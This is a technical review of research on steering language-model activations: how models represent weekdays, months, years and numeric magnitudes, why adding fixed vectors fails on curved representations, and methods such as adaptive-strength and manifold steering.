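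The two groups edited different parts of the network. Engels and colleagues edited the token for the starting day or month in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and these edits worked mostly in early layers. In their main experiments, Feucht and colleagues edited the last token around layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, attention heads copied the day to the last token at layers 15 to 17, just before the point where Llama 3.1 8B combines it with the duration.

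The circle edits averaged away any separate number for the day that the starting token may have held, yet the models still responded to the new day. The circle must therefore have contained enough information for the later layers. If Llama 3.1 works the same way, it converts the month from a position on the circle into a number before the addition. By layer 18 the conversion is complete enough that one of the 28 neurons responds the same way to June and to 06:00.

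The model then has to convert the sum back into a month. The circle that appears at the last token in layers 22 to 25 fits this account, because it may represent a sum that the model has already computed and converted. Engels and colleagues suggested that the circle of answers they found in Mistral at layer 25 might come from the Clock or Pizza algorithm, but a model that adds in base ten and then converts the result would produce it too. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how Llama converts 14 to February.

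Haim and McNamee provide evidence from more models that the starting value matters in early layers and the answer in late ones. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on months, weekdays and a 12-hour clock. At each layer, they averaged the activations on the starting month's token for each month, then added the difference between two months' averages to that token's activations. They did the same for the duration. Separately, they averaged the last token's activations for each month the model predicted, and added the difference between two of those averages to the last token's activations. They measured how much the logit of the new answer rose relative to that of the old one.

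In all three models, changing the input tokens had its main effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the predicted month at the last token had its main effect in the last third. The transition was sharp and occurred at a similar depth in all three tasks.

In a 32-layer model such as Llama 3.1, the last third begins around layer 21, some layers after the sum appears. How Haim and McNamee built their averages could explain the delay. Half of their July questions sum to 7 and half to 19, so at layer 18 the July average would mix two numbers. It would represent July more cleanly only after the model had converted both sums into the same month. They did not test this explanation, and their results are equally compatible with rotation at an intermediate layer.

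They also changed the direction of the whole activation vector, as opposed to its angle on the circle of months, while keeping its length. At the last token, this edit worked well in the late layers, whereas changing only the length had almost no effect anywhere. Their explanation is that the output layer multiplies the activation by fixed weights, so the direction determines which token scores highest and the length mainly determines by how much.

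Changing the direction alone on the input tokens had little effect at any depth, even though every model has readable geometry there. Haim and McNamee conclude that a structure can be readable without being able to steer the prediction. The small effect is hard to reconcile with the circle edits, which replaced most of the early activation and still changed the answer. Haim and McNamee's explanation covers the output layer but doesn't clearly account for the early failure, so we should be cautious about concluding that directions don't matter in early layers.

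The evidence for base-ten calendar arithmetic comes from one model, tested on questions that require counting forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not test "four months before July" or ask how many months separate July from September. Mistral, in which Engels and colleagues did their most detailed work, might still rotate around the calendar circle. Patching activations from its months questions into addition prompts would help to settle this, because if the model had only rotated, those activations would not distinguish a sum of 3 from a sum of 15.

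## Moving along number and magnitude representations in graded steps

Researchers could test edits to all seven weekdays and all twelve months, but birth years, populations and elevations take far more values. For these quantities, a researcher can choose a direction that seems to encode size, add increasing amounts of it to an activation, and check whether the number in the model's answer rises with the amount added.

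### Dose and response

Let h be an activation, u the direction and α the dose, meaning how much of u the researcher adds. The edited activation is h + αu, and y(α) is the number that the model then gives. The response is monotonic if y(α) never falls as α rises. Its slope between two doses is

(y(α₂) − y(α₁)) / (α₂ − α₁)

For birth years, the slope is measured in years per unit of dose. The response saturates if larger doses stop changing the answer. A side effect is a change in another attribute, such as a person's death year when the edit was meant to change the birth year.

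A common summary is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces the doses and the answers with their ranks and correlates those. It is 1 if every increase in dose raises the answer and near 0 if the two are unrelated. Because it uses only the order, it doesn't measure the slope, and it can be high even when the answer changes in a sudden jump. If a model gave one answer for the lower half of the doses and a single larger answer for the upper half, the rank correlation would still be 0.87.

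### Birth years and populations

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) ran this test on Llama 2 7B and 13B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. For each property, they took 1,000 well-known people or places and asked the model questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They recorded the activation on the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers, and the number the model gave, whether or not it was correct.

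They used partial least squares regression to find directions along which the activations vary together with the model's answers. The first direction is a sum of the activations, after subtracting their average, with each one weighted by its answer minus the average answer. Later directions account for what the earlier ones miss. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions together predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Elevation was the hardest property to predict, with an R² of 0.43.

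Heinzerling and Inui then edited the activations for 100 new people or places, one direction at a time. They used 80 doses spanning the range of the training activations along that direction. Each edit covered five layers and up to four tokens, because later layers can partly undo a narrower edit. The table gives some of Llama 2 13B's answers for Popper, born in 1902, and for the German town of Zittau, with the doses rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

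| Dose | Popper's birth year | Population of Zittau |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.7 | 1968 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.4 | 1957 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.2 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| −1.0 | 1880 | 12,000 |

Both responses have a rank correlation of 0.98, but their slopes are very uneven. The correlation for Popper's birth year is below 1 only because some answers repeat. The smallest positive dose leaves the birth year unchanged, and the next one adds 27 years. The largest positive dose adds 110 years, while the largest negative dose subtracts only 22. For Zittau, the smallest positive dose multiplies the population by 250. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model may be more likely to produce numbers that are common in its training text, since 1.3 billion was once the population of China and 7.5 billion that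 of the world.

The direction that best predicts a property isn't always the best one to edit. The table's results for Popper come from editing along the fifth direction. Editing along the first direction lowered the answer to 1619 at moderate negative doses, but the answer rose to 1888 at a larger negative dose.

Averaged over the 100 test cases, the rank correlation in Llama 2 13B was 0.90 for the year a person started work, 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Heinzerling and Inui interpret the low values as a sign that the model encodes those properties less well. Their regressions don't support this explanation, because population and longitude both had an R² of 0.79, far above elevation's 0.43. Longitude also wraps round at 180°, so no straight direction can put all longitudes in order.

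The edits also had large side effects. Adding the birth-year direction changed the death years that Llama 2 13B gave, with a rank correlation of 0.68. That might be reasonable, since someone born later usually dies later, but side effects were common across all the properties. In Llama 2 7B, the average rank correlation was 0.65 for the targeted property and 0.53 for the others. In the 13B model, the averages were 0.85 and 0.58. (The 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the separate figures for longitude and population, so they were probably calculated differently.) Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use one general direction from small to large for many properties, while the larger model also has more specific ones.

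### Larger, but by how much?

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, tried a similar edit while Mistral 7B added four-digit numbers. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of the model's answer from the last token's activation. They then scaled the probe's weight vector to length 2 and added it to the activation in six consecutive layers each time the model generated a token. They counted the edit as a success if the model's answer became larger.

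The highest success rate on 1,000 questions was 0.73, for layers 14 to 19. Zhu and colleagues compared this with two baselines. One, a "null" edit, added a unit vector in the activation's own direction, which lengthens the activation without turning it. The other added a unit vector in a random direction, to check whether any disturbance of that size would raise the answer. Adding the probe direction succeeded far more often than the null edit. Subtracting the probe direction made answers smaller, and worked best in roughly the same layers. Both results make it unlikely that the edit merely damaged the calculation.

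For 2936 + 3519, the unedited model correctly answered 6455. Editing layers 14 to 19 changed the answer to 12515. The same edit in layers 0 to 5 produced meaningless text, and it had no effect in layers 25 to 30.

The success measure would have treated 6456, 12515 and 99999 alike. An edit could pass just by making the model write an extra digit, so the 0.73 is evidence that the direction affects the answer's size but not that it controls the value. A stricter test would compare the actual change in the answer with the intended change. Each edit raises the probe's reading by 2‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the length of W. Since the reading is a base-2 logarithm, this should multiply the answer by 2^(2‖W‖).

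Zhu and colleagues also tried to shift the answer by a chosen amount d. They added dW/‖W‖² to the activation, which raises the probe's reading by exactly d, but the model kept giving its original answer. They suggest that adding a vector may take the activation out of the subspace that the model uses for numbers, and that a rotation might work better.

The edit may also have been too small. It is the shortest movement that changes the probe's reading by d, but the model's activations for two different sums may be much farther apart. The probes were also imprecise. At every layer, fewer than half of their readings came within 1% of the true number, so an edit based on them would be unlikely to produce an exact sum.

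Comparing slopes is a stronger test than counting larger answers. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) compared slopes for verb bias, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a verb favours "gave a book to her" over "gave her a book". They extracted steering vectors from sentences with 22 different verbs, edited the verb bias inside each vector, and added the vectors to new sentences in Llama 2 13B. The edit formula is similar to the one that failed for Zhu's sums, but it works on a few principal components.

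Without edits, vectors from verbs with a higher bias made the model favour the "to her" form more strongly, so the slope across verbs was positive. When Zhou, McCoy and Frank changed each bias b to 1 − b, the slope became negative. When they gave all the verbs the same bias, it became almost flat. A direction that pushed every sentence towards the "to her" form by the same amount could pass a test for an increase alone, but it couldn't reverse the slope. The slopes don't show, however, whether the model's preference changed by exactly the intended amount.

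### Short and long ranges

Moving in a straight line can work for small changes even if the values lie on a curve. On a circle of radius 1, the straight line between two points 20° apart stays within 0.02 of the arc. If the points are 120° apart, the middle of the line is halfway between the arc and the centre.

Suppose an edit starts on this circle and moves along the tangent, and the later layers use only the angle. A dose of α then changes the angle by arctan α. A dose of 0.1 gives 5.7°, almost the same as moving 0.1 along the arc. A dose of 1 gives 45°, while moving the same distance along the arc would give 57°. No dose can change the angle by more than 90°, so curvature alone can cause saturation. This could explain the long plateaus in Popper's birth year, but so could the model's bias toward particular years.

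*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* describes circular representations of individual digits. Moving along a direction for overall size wouldn't necessarily rotate these representations to the matching angles, so an edit meant to change 42 to 47 could raise the apparent size but leave the last digit at 2.

In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, replacing the activation on one digit changed only that digit of the number the model added. They gave Mistral 7B the sum 5678 + 1234 and replaced the layer-8 activation on the "7" with one from a run in which the first number was 9999. Their probes could read from a digit's token the number up to that digit, which would be 567 in the original run and 999 in the other. If the model had used that number, it should have answered as if the first number were 9998. Instead it answered 6932, as if the first number were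 5698.

Models may also represent larger numbers closer together. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) recorded activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Distances between the activations matched differences between the numbers' logarithms much better than differences between the numbers themselves. In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic fit had an R² of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for the linear fit.

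If the spacing is logarithmic, a fixed step multiplies a number instead of adding to it, so a step that turns 10 into 20 would turn 500 into 1,000. The difference is easy to miss over a short range. A step from 50 to 60 looks like adding ten, but five such steps from 50 lead to about 124 instead of 100. The choice of method can also hide the logarithmic spacing. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) detected it with principal component analysis but not with partial least squares, the method Heinzerling and Inui used to find their directions.

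### Moving magnitudes in a comparison

Cacioli also tested whether the models use this logarithmic direction when they compare numbers. He trained a linear probe to predict the logarithm of a number and added the probe's direction to activations at four doses from 0.25 to 1. His preregistered test, which used pairs of numbers written in digits, failed. He attributes this to the models' near-perfect accuracy on those questions, which left little room for an edit to change the answers.

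He then ran an exploratory test with questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. At layer 5 of Llama, the edit changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of random directions, and the effect changed consistently with the dose. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions and did not depend on the dose. (The paper gives this effect as 1.1 points in the text and 0.1 in a table, both small.) In Mistral, the effect also changed consistently with the dose at an earlier layer but not at the layer with the clearest spacing.

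This is weak evidence that early layers use the direction, because the effect is small and the analysis was exploratory. The result at layer 23 is also hard to interpret because, with only 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, the probe fitted the data perfectly at every layer, and many other directions would have fitted equally well. The probe was also trained on digits, while the questions included numbers written as words. Cacioli notes that the late layers could still use magnitude in a way that moving along one straight direction would not reveal.

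### Years in order in GPT-2

GPT-2 small's representation of years is an earlier case of a clear picture without clear causal support. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tested the model on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible next token is any two-digit number above 32. The score was the total probability of years after the start year minus the total probability of the start year and earlier years. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%, where 100% is perfect.

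They traced the task to a small group of attention heads, which carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and four late feed-forward layers, which raise the probabilities of later years. When these heads and layers received inputs with the start year ending in 01, while the rest of the model received the real sentence, the score fell to −36.6%, which shows that they depend on information about the start year.

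In the top two principal components of the activations that enter those feed-forward layers, the start years increase clockwise. But when Hanna and colleagues removed these components, the model's performance barely changed. They also removed the year information that a linear method could extract from the attention heads' output. This lowered the score from 81.7% to 64.7%, so the model kept most of its ability.

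The model may instead identify the start year by its token. The attention heads' outputs point most strongly towards that token, which could give the later layers a label for the year. Hanna and colleagues think those layers may then use something like a lookup table of later years.

These results don't prove that the curve has a causal role, but they don't rule it out, because another copy of the year could have made up for the loss. A graded edit would test whether the curve is sufficient to control the model's cutoff. If so, moving the activation for 1732 along the curve to the position for 1745 should move the cutoff from 32 to 45, and the positions in between should move it through the years in order.

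## Why adding a fixed vector fails on a curved feature

On a curve, the right direction for a steering vector depends on where the activation starts, and a long step in any one direction leaves the curve. We can calculate these errors exactly for weekdays on an ideal circle.

### Cutting across the circle

Take two days an angle Δ apart, and add a fraction t of the vector from the first to the second. The new point's distance from the centre is

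radius = √(1 − 4t(1 − t) sin²(Δ/2))

Halfway along the straight line, the radius simplifies to cos(Δ/2), which is 0.90 for neighbouring days, 0.62 for days two apart and 0.22 for days three apart. The line from Monday to Thursday therefore passes close to the centre, where small errors change the angle much more. A disturbance of 0.1 in the plane can turn a point on the circle by at most 5.7°, but a point at radius 0.22 by up to 27°.

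The angle also changes unevenly along the line. A quarter of the way from Monday to Thursday, the point has turned only 11.7° of the 154.3° between the two days. If later layers chose the day with the nearest angle, the model would treat the activation as Monday for the first 36% of the path, as Tuesday until 50%, as Wednesday until 64%, and as Thursday after that. Adding the vector in equal steps would therefore produce a long plateau at Monday, a quick change through Tuesday and Wednesday, and another long plateau at Thursday, even in a model that reads every angle perfectly.

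### The right vector from the wrong day

Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday moves us one day later only if we start at Monday. The table shows what happens when we add it to each day, with positions counted in day-steps from Monday.

| Start | Intended day | Position after the edit | Radius | Nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (0) | Tuesday (1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tuesday |
| Tuesday (1) | Wednesday (2) | 1.58 | 1.58 | Wednesday |
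| Wednesday (2) | Thursday (3) | 2.12 | 1.86 | Wednesday |
| Thursday (3) | Friday (4) | 2.65 | 1.76 | Thursday |
| Friday (4) | Saturday (5) | 3.20 | 1.32 | Thursday |
| Saturday (5) | Sunday (6) | 3.85 | 0.63 | Friday |
| Sunday (6) | Monday (7) | 7.00 | 0.25 | Monday |

Adding the vector to Thursday's activation moves it slightly back towards Wednesday and leaves it 1.76 times as far from the centre as any real day. Adding it to Friday's or Saturday's activation gives a result closest to the previous day, so the edit moves the day backwards instead of forwards. A researcher who tested the vector only on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday would conclude that it worked.

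Adding a larger multiple of the vector doesn't help. No multiple can rotate an activation that starts at Monday by more than 115.7°, or 2.25 day-steps, so the activation can reach Wednesday's part of the circle but not Thursday's.

### When the average cancels

Researchers usually compute a steering vector by averaging the differences between many pairs of examples. If we pair each day of the week with the next, these differences average to zero. The same happens on any closed curve, however uneven, because the steps return to the starting point and so sum to zero.

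An incomplete set of examples gives a vector that looks more useful than it is. If the pairs start only on Monday through Friday, the days in the middle cancel and the five steps add up to Saturday minus Monday. Their average points from Monday towards Saturday and has a length of 0.31, compared with 0.87 for a single step. Its direction depends on which days are missing from the data and does not represent "one day later".

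On an open arc, the steps add up to the straight line from one end to the other, so the average vector points along that line and matches the arc's direction only in places.

### What addition still does well

Adding a fixed vector works when a researcher knows both the starting point and the target. If an activation sits at the centroid for Monday, adding the Thursday centroid minus the Monday centroid moves it exactly to the Thursday centroid. If the activation differs a little from the Monday centroid, the edit keeps that difference. Haim and McNamee changed models' answers to month questions in this way. The straight path between centroids crosses the inside of the circle, but a full-strength edit uses only the path's endpoint. Problems arise at intermediate strengths, at strengths above 1, and when the starting point is unknown.

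Layer normalisation corrects some of these errors by rescaling the activation to a standard size before each transformer block and before the model computes its logits. If the weekday plane were the whole activation, rescaling would put every point except the exact centre back on the circle. The edited Thursday would return from radius 1.76 to radius 1, but it would still be at 2.65 day-steps, because rescaling doesn't change its angle.

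In a real model, normalisation corrects the radius less, because it rescales the whole activation and the circle is only a small part of it. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the rest of the activation has length 3. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the total length falls from 3.16 to 3.01. Restoring that length multiplies the whole activation by 1.05, which raises the radius only from 0.22 to 0.23.

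### Steering an inferred mean

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Raphaël Sarfati and colleagues compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a distribution over those numbers. After about 100 numbers, the mean and standard deviation of this distribution closely match those of the distribution that produced the list.

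When the spread is 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 form a curved arc. To move the mean from 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues took final-layer activations for 300 and added half the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300. By the time the mean reached 500, the model's predicted distribution had become far too wide. When they instead moved the activations along a smooth curve through the centroids, the mean shifted while the spread stayed near 100.

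The straight path wouldn't fail if the model's distributions were perfectly normal. Only layer normalisation and a fixed matrix come between a final-layer activation and the logits, so if we ignore the normalisation, the halfway activation gives the average of the two sets of logits. For exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a spread of 100, that average gives a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same spread. But if each distribution gave 1% of its probability evenly to all 1,000 numbers, the halfway distribution would have a spread of about 190. The widening may therefore come from the unlikely numbers far from each mean, though the steering experiment doesn't test this.

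The model can also produce a wide distribution around 500 without steering. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues changed the list's mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. They interpret the wider spread as uncertainty about what the list represents. Linear steering clearly takes the activation off the arc for a spread of 100, but it may still leave the activation near states that the model reaches by itself when the evidence conflicts.

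Adding a second fixed steering vector probably wouldn't repair the spread, because the right correction seems to depend on the mean. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one curve for changes in the mean and another for changes in the spread, then added the two shifts together. The sums didn't match the real centroids for the same combinations of mean and spread.

They also tried steering with probes, training a classifier with a separate weight vector for each mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. A probe that separated 300 from 350 worked on nearby pairs of means but lost accuracy further along the arc. Adding the difference between the weight vectors for 700 and 300 again made the distribution too wide. A second version fitted a smooth curve through the main patterns of similarity among the weight vectors and used it to choose a direction for each target mean. This kept the spread steady, but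 only between about 300 and 500.

These results are good evidence that curvature causes the unwanted widening, at least for one small model and a numerical task. Straight paths can do even worse on a curve that folds back on itself. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports such a case, in which distances along the curve of outputs had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the corresponding activation curve, but only 0.06 with straight-line distances between activations.

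### Steering broad behaviours

Most work on steering vectors concerns broad behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests or flattering the user. These behaviours have no obvious circle or arc on which to calculate the error. The standard method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), computes the vector by averaging the activation differences between paired examples that do and don't show the behaviour.

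Joschka Braun applied CAA to 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat for his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Steering lowered the probability of the intended answer on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. A shortage of data doesn't explain this, because most of the vectors had nearly stopped changing direction by 150 pairs and Braun used 250. Rewriting the training prompts didn't solve it either. Seven kinds of prompt gave vectors with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors performed about equally well, and largely the same behaviours were hard to steer with each.

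Two measurements predicted how well a behaviour could be steered. One was how closely the individual differences agreed in direction with their average. The other was how well the positive and negative examples separated along the line between their means, relative to their spread.

A curved feature would lower the first measurement, the average cosine similarity between the differences and the steering vector. When all the differences have the same length, this average equals the steering vector's length divided by the length of a difference. For the five steps that start on Monday through Friday, it is 0.31/0.87, or 0.36. For all seven steps of the week, the steering vector is zero. In Braun's data, too, the differences for the less steerable behaviours were long compared with the steering vector.

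A straight feature can also give an average cosine similarity of 0.36. This happens if every pair differs by the same vector plus unrelated variation that is perpendicular to that vector and 2.6 times as long. Low similarity therefore doesn't distinguish curvature in the feature from differences in wording or topic between the examples.

The shifts in the wrong direction are better evidence that something is non-linear. If all the layers after the edit were linear, adding one vector would change the logit difference by the same amount on every question, so it would shift either every question in the right direction or none. A mixture of right and wrong shifts means the effect depends on the starting activation. A curved feature could cause this, as it does for Friday and Saturday in the weekday table, but so could later layers that respond non-linearly to a straight feature. Braun attributes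 the unreliability to behaviours that a single direction approximates badly. This is plausible, but his experiments don't test a curved alternative.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) looks for differences within one behaviour, corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction from people). The study grouped the activations of the negative examples into clusters and calculated a steering vector for each. These vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the vector for the whole dataset. A curved feature would produce this result because each region of a curve has its own direction, but separate groups of topics or phrasings could produce it too. The study's steering method maps activations into a space where curved patterns are easier to follow, edits them there, and maps the edit back, so the size of the edit depends on the starting activation.

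### Sensitive directions in the later layers

Curvature can also describe how sharply the model's output responds to an edit. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured this with what they call the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss −log p with respect to the steering vector. Here p is the probability of a token that signals the desired behaviour. A large value in some direction means that the loss curves steeply there. Softmax alone makes some of these values non-zero, so the steering Hessian could have large entries even if all the model's features were straight and all its later layers linear.

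Azizi and colleagues estimated the 15 most sensitive directions, which they call sharp, and removed the part of each CAA vector that lay along them. This part made up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length. They compared the original and cleaned vectors on text generated by Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, steering at different layers. The three tasks were expressing positive sentiment, resisting flattery of the user, and refusing harmful requests. The cleaned vector did better in all 25 comparisons. Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. A CAA vector meant to increase refusals reduced them to 36–44%, while the cleaned version raised them to 88–98%.

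This is good evidence that a small part of the vector caused much of the damage to generated text. It doesn't explain the wrong-way shifts that Braun measured on single answers, because removing the sharp part barely changed the probabilities of the first generated token. Azizi and colleagues report that steering with the sharp part alone reversed the intended behaviour on 53–100% of inputs, but they counted an input as reversed whenever the steered model gave the target token less probability than its opposite, even if the unsteered model already did so. Random vectors scored 60–86% on this measure in most conditions, so the lower rates for sharp directions aren't remarkable.

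Each of their vectors also came from only 20 pairs of examples, whereas Braun needed about 150 to get a stable direction. Some of what they removed could be sampling error that happened to fall in a sensitive direction.

The sharp directions also don't look like the plane of a curved feature. Azizi and colleagues found that they barely overlap with the 15 directions in which activations varied most, about as little as two random sets of directions would. The weekday circle, by contrast, appears in the top two principal components at many layers. The sharp directions are therefore more likely to reflect how later layers amplify small changes than how activations bend from one value to another.

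### Straight concepts that overlap

In a rival account, every concept still lies on a straight line. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a space with d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to each other. If a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap, and changing one concept will also change others.

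Each prompt has a central axis, defined as running from the prompt's activation to the activation for an answer that expresses the desired concept. A steering vector averaged over other prompts will have one part along this axis and another perpendicular to it. In this account, the direction of the perpendicular part determines whether it helps bring out the concept or strengthens competing ones. Since different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis, knowing the axis isn't enough to tell which perpendicular directions will help.

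Gao and colleagues tested this with 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector in Gemma, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. They also trained vectors to produce a target answer for individual prompts and measured the loss at points around the axis. Some sideways directions consistently helped produce the answer and others consistently hindered it, and these directions were much the same at different positions along the axis.

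The experiments support the claim that the same vector can help on one prompt and hinder on another, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed cause. Overlapping concepts alone wouldn't produce opposite effects if the later layers were linear, so the explanation also depends on its assumption about which mixtures bring out a concept. A curved representation or a non-linear response in later layers could also make the vector help in some regions and hinder in others.

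Gao and colleagues also compared pairs of prompts for the same concept. The similarity of their axes was almost uncorrelated (−0.034) with the difference between the steering strengths at which the concept first appeared. This is also evidence against a simple version of the curvature explanation. On a single circle with one target, two prompts whose axes point the same way must start from the same place, so one steering vector should affect them alike. But the measured strengths depended on another language model's judgements of the text, and noise in those judgements could hide a real relationship. The result is compatible with Braun's because he compared whole behaviours rather than individual prompts.

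Curvature is therefore still a plausible cause of unreliable steering for broad behaviours, but these experiments have not isolated it. A more direct test would place prompts along a fitted curve, add the same vector to all of them, and check whether the effect changes sign with position, as it does in the weekday table.

### Keeping addition but changing its strength

If large steps cause the damage, a researcher can keep the steering vector and choose its strength separately for each activation. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest strength that keeps the edited activation close to examples of the desired behaviour. The method reduces the activations to a few principal components and measures closeness with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the examples vary little. The limit is the distance within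 which 95% of the examples fall.

Let h be the activation, v the steering vector and α its strength. The squared distance stays within the limit when aα² + bα + c ≤ 0, where a, b and c depend on h, v and the examples. If the line through h in the direction of v enters the permitted region, the method uses the larger root, where the line leaves the region. If the line misses the region, the method uses −b/2a, the strength that minimizes the squared distance. It repeats this at each token and at each layer where v separates the two kinds of example well enough.

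Vogels and colleagues tested six models. Their score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrects or, if steering makes things worse, the negative of the share of good answers it spoils. In Llama 3.1 8B, their method averaged 0.64 over three text-generation tasks, compared with 0.36 for CAA at a fixed strength of 1.5. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, was nearly the same at 4.60 and 4.48. MERA, which also adapts the strength but doesn't check the distance, scored −0.06 with a perplexity of 11.93. Its calibration on a dataset of spam messages could explain part of this failure.

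The adaptive method didn't always beat a fixed strength. On the refusal task in Gemma 2 2B, plain CAA at strength 1 scored 0.93 with a perplexity of 6.86, while the adaptive method scored 0.92 with a perplexity of 7.85. A well-chosen fixed strength can evidently be enough, but the best strength varies between models and tasks.

Adapting the strength prevents overshoot but doesn't correct a wrong direction. Suppose we want to move Thursday to Tuesday using the Monday-to-Tuesday vector, and the examples of Tuesday form a small round cloud. The line through Thursday in that direction misses the cloud and comes closest to it at a strength of −0.40. The edited point is then 3.32 day-steps from Monday, still nearest to Thursday, and has covered almost none of the distance to Tuesday.

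The distance check can also miss the hole in the middle of a ring. If the examples cover all seven days equally, their average is the centre of the circle. Every day then has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.41 in the plane, while the centre has a distance of 0, so the centre would count as the most typical point even though no day lies there.

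## Steering along a fitted curve

A researcher can avoid the hole in the middle of the ring by fitting a curve through the activations for the days of the week and steering along it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays, months, letters and ages, and compared the results with those from straight paths between the same endpoints. They argue not only that curved paths steer better, but also that the curve in the activations and a matching curve in the model's outputs reflect one underlying structure.

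### From activations to a curve

The prompts are simple addition problems in words, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The edits change the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. Wurgaft and colleagues group the activations by answer, so the Wednesday centroid is the mean activation over all prompts whose correct answer is Wednesday, whatever the starting day. Their circle therefore represents answers, whereas the one Engels and colleagues edited represents starting days. The method has six steps.

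1. Record the activation for every prompt in the task, and find the 64 principal components of these activations.
2. Average the 64 coordinates over all prompts with the same answer, which gives one centroid per answer.
3. Give each centroid a position u. For letters and ages, u is the answer's place in the order. For weekdays and months, it is the centroid's angle in the plane of the first two components.
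4. Fit a cubic spline s(u), a chain of cubic polynomials that join smoothly. It passes exactly through every centroid, and for weekdays and months it closes into a loop.
5. To steer from one answer to another, take 50 values of u between their positions and calculate s(u) for each.
6. Write each point into the activation, leave everything outside the 64 components as it was, and finish the run.

If t runs from 0 to 1, h₀ and h₁ are the two centroids, and u₀ and u₁ are their positions on the curve, the two kinds of path are

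linear steering: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

manifold steering: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Linear steering averages the two points, and manifold steering averages their positions along the curve before turning the result back into a point. Let V be the matrix whose 64 columns are the component directions, m the average activation and z the point on the curve. Step 6 then replaces an activation h with

h* = h + V(z − Vᵀ(h − m))

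Linear steering also replaced the whole activation, while steering along the curve replaced only 64 components. This shouldn't matter for weekdays and letters. The weekday task has 49 prompts and the letters task 48, so their activations can vary in at most 48 and 47 directions. The 64 components contain all of that variation, and the rest of the activation is the same for every prompt. The months task has 84 prompts and the ages task 909, so the extra replacement could help or hurt linear steering on those tasks.

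### Measuring how natural an output is

To judge a path, Wurgaft and colleagues needed to know which outputs the model produces without any edit. For each weekday prompt they recorded eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. They averaged these by answer and took the square root of each number. Since the squares of the new numbers add up to 1, every distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q is the straight-line distance between their points, divided by √2 so that it runs from 0 to 1:

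d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The behaviour manifold is a second spline through the averaged points, adjusted to stay on the sphere. For weekdays it forms a loop, because the model puts most of the probability on one day and much of the rest on that day's neighbours.

Even without interventions, distances along the activation curve closely match those along the behaviour manifold, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations match the behaviour distances less well, with correlations from 0.89 for weekdays down to 0.36 for ages.

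For letters and ages, the method itself could produce most of this agreement. If the age centroids were all equally far from one another, a curve that visited them in numerical order would still have about the same length for each year, and so would a curve through equally unordered outputs. Distances along the two curves would correlate almost perfectly, while straight-line distances would be useless. The weekday and month results are more informative because the order of the days and months comes from the activations.

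The measure of unnaturalness uses a close relative of the Hellinger distance, the Bhattacharyya distance:

D(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

At each point on a steering path, Wurgaft and colleagues measure the distance from the model's output to the nearest point on the behaviour manifold. They call the total of these distances the path's energy. They define it as an integral, but the values they report are sums over 50 points on the path.

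| Task | Manifold steering | Linear steering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
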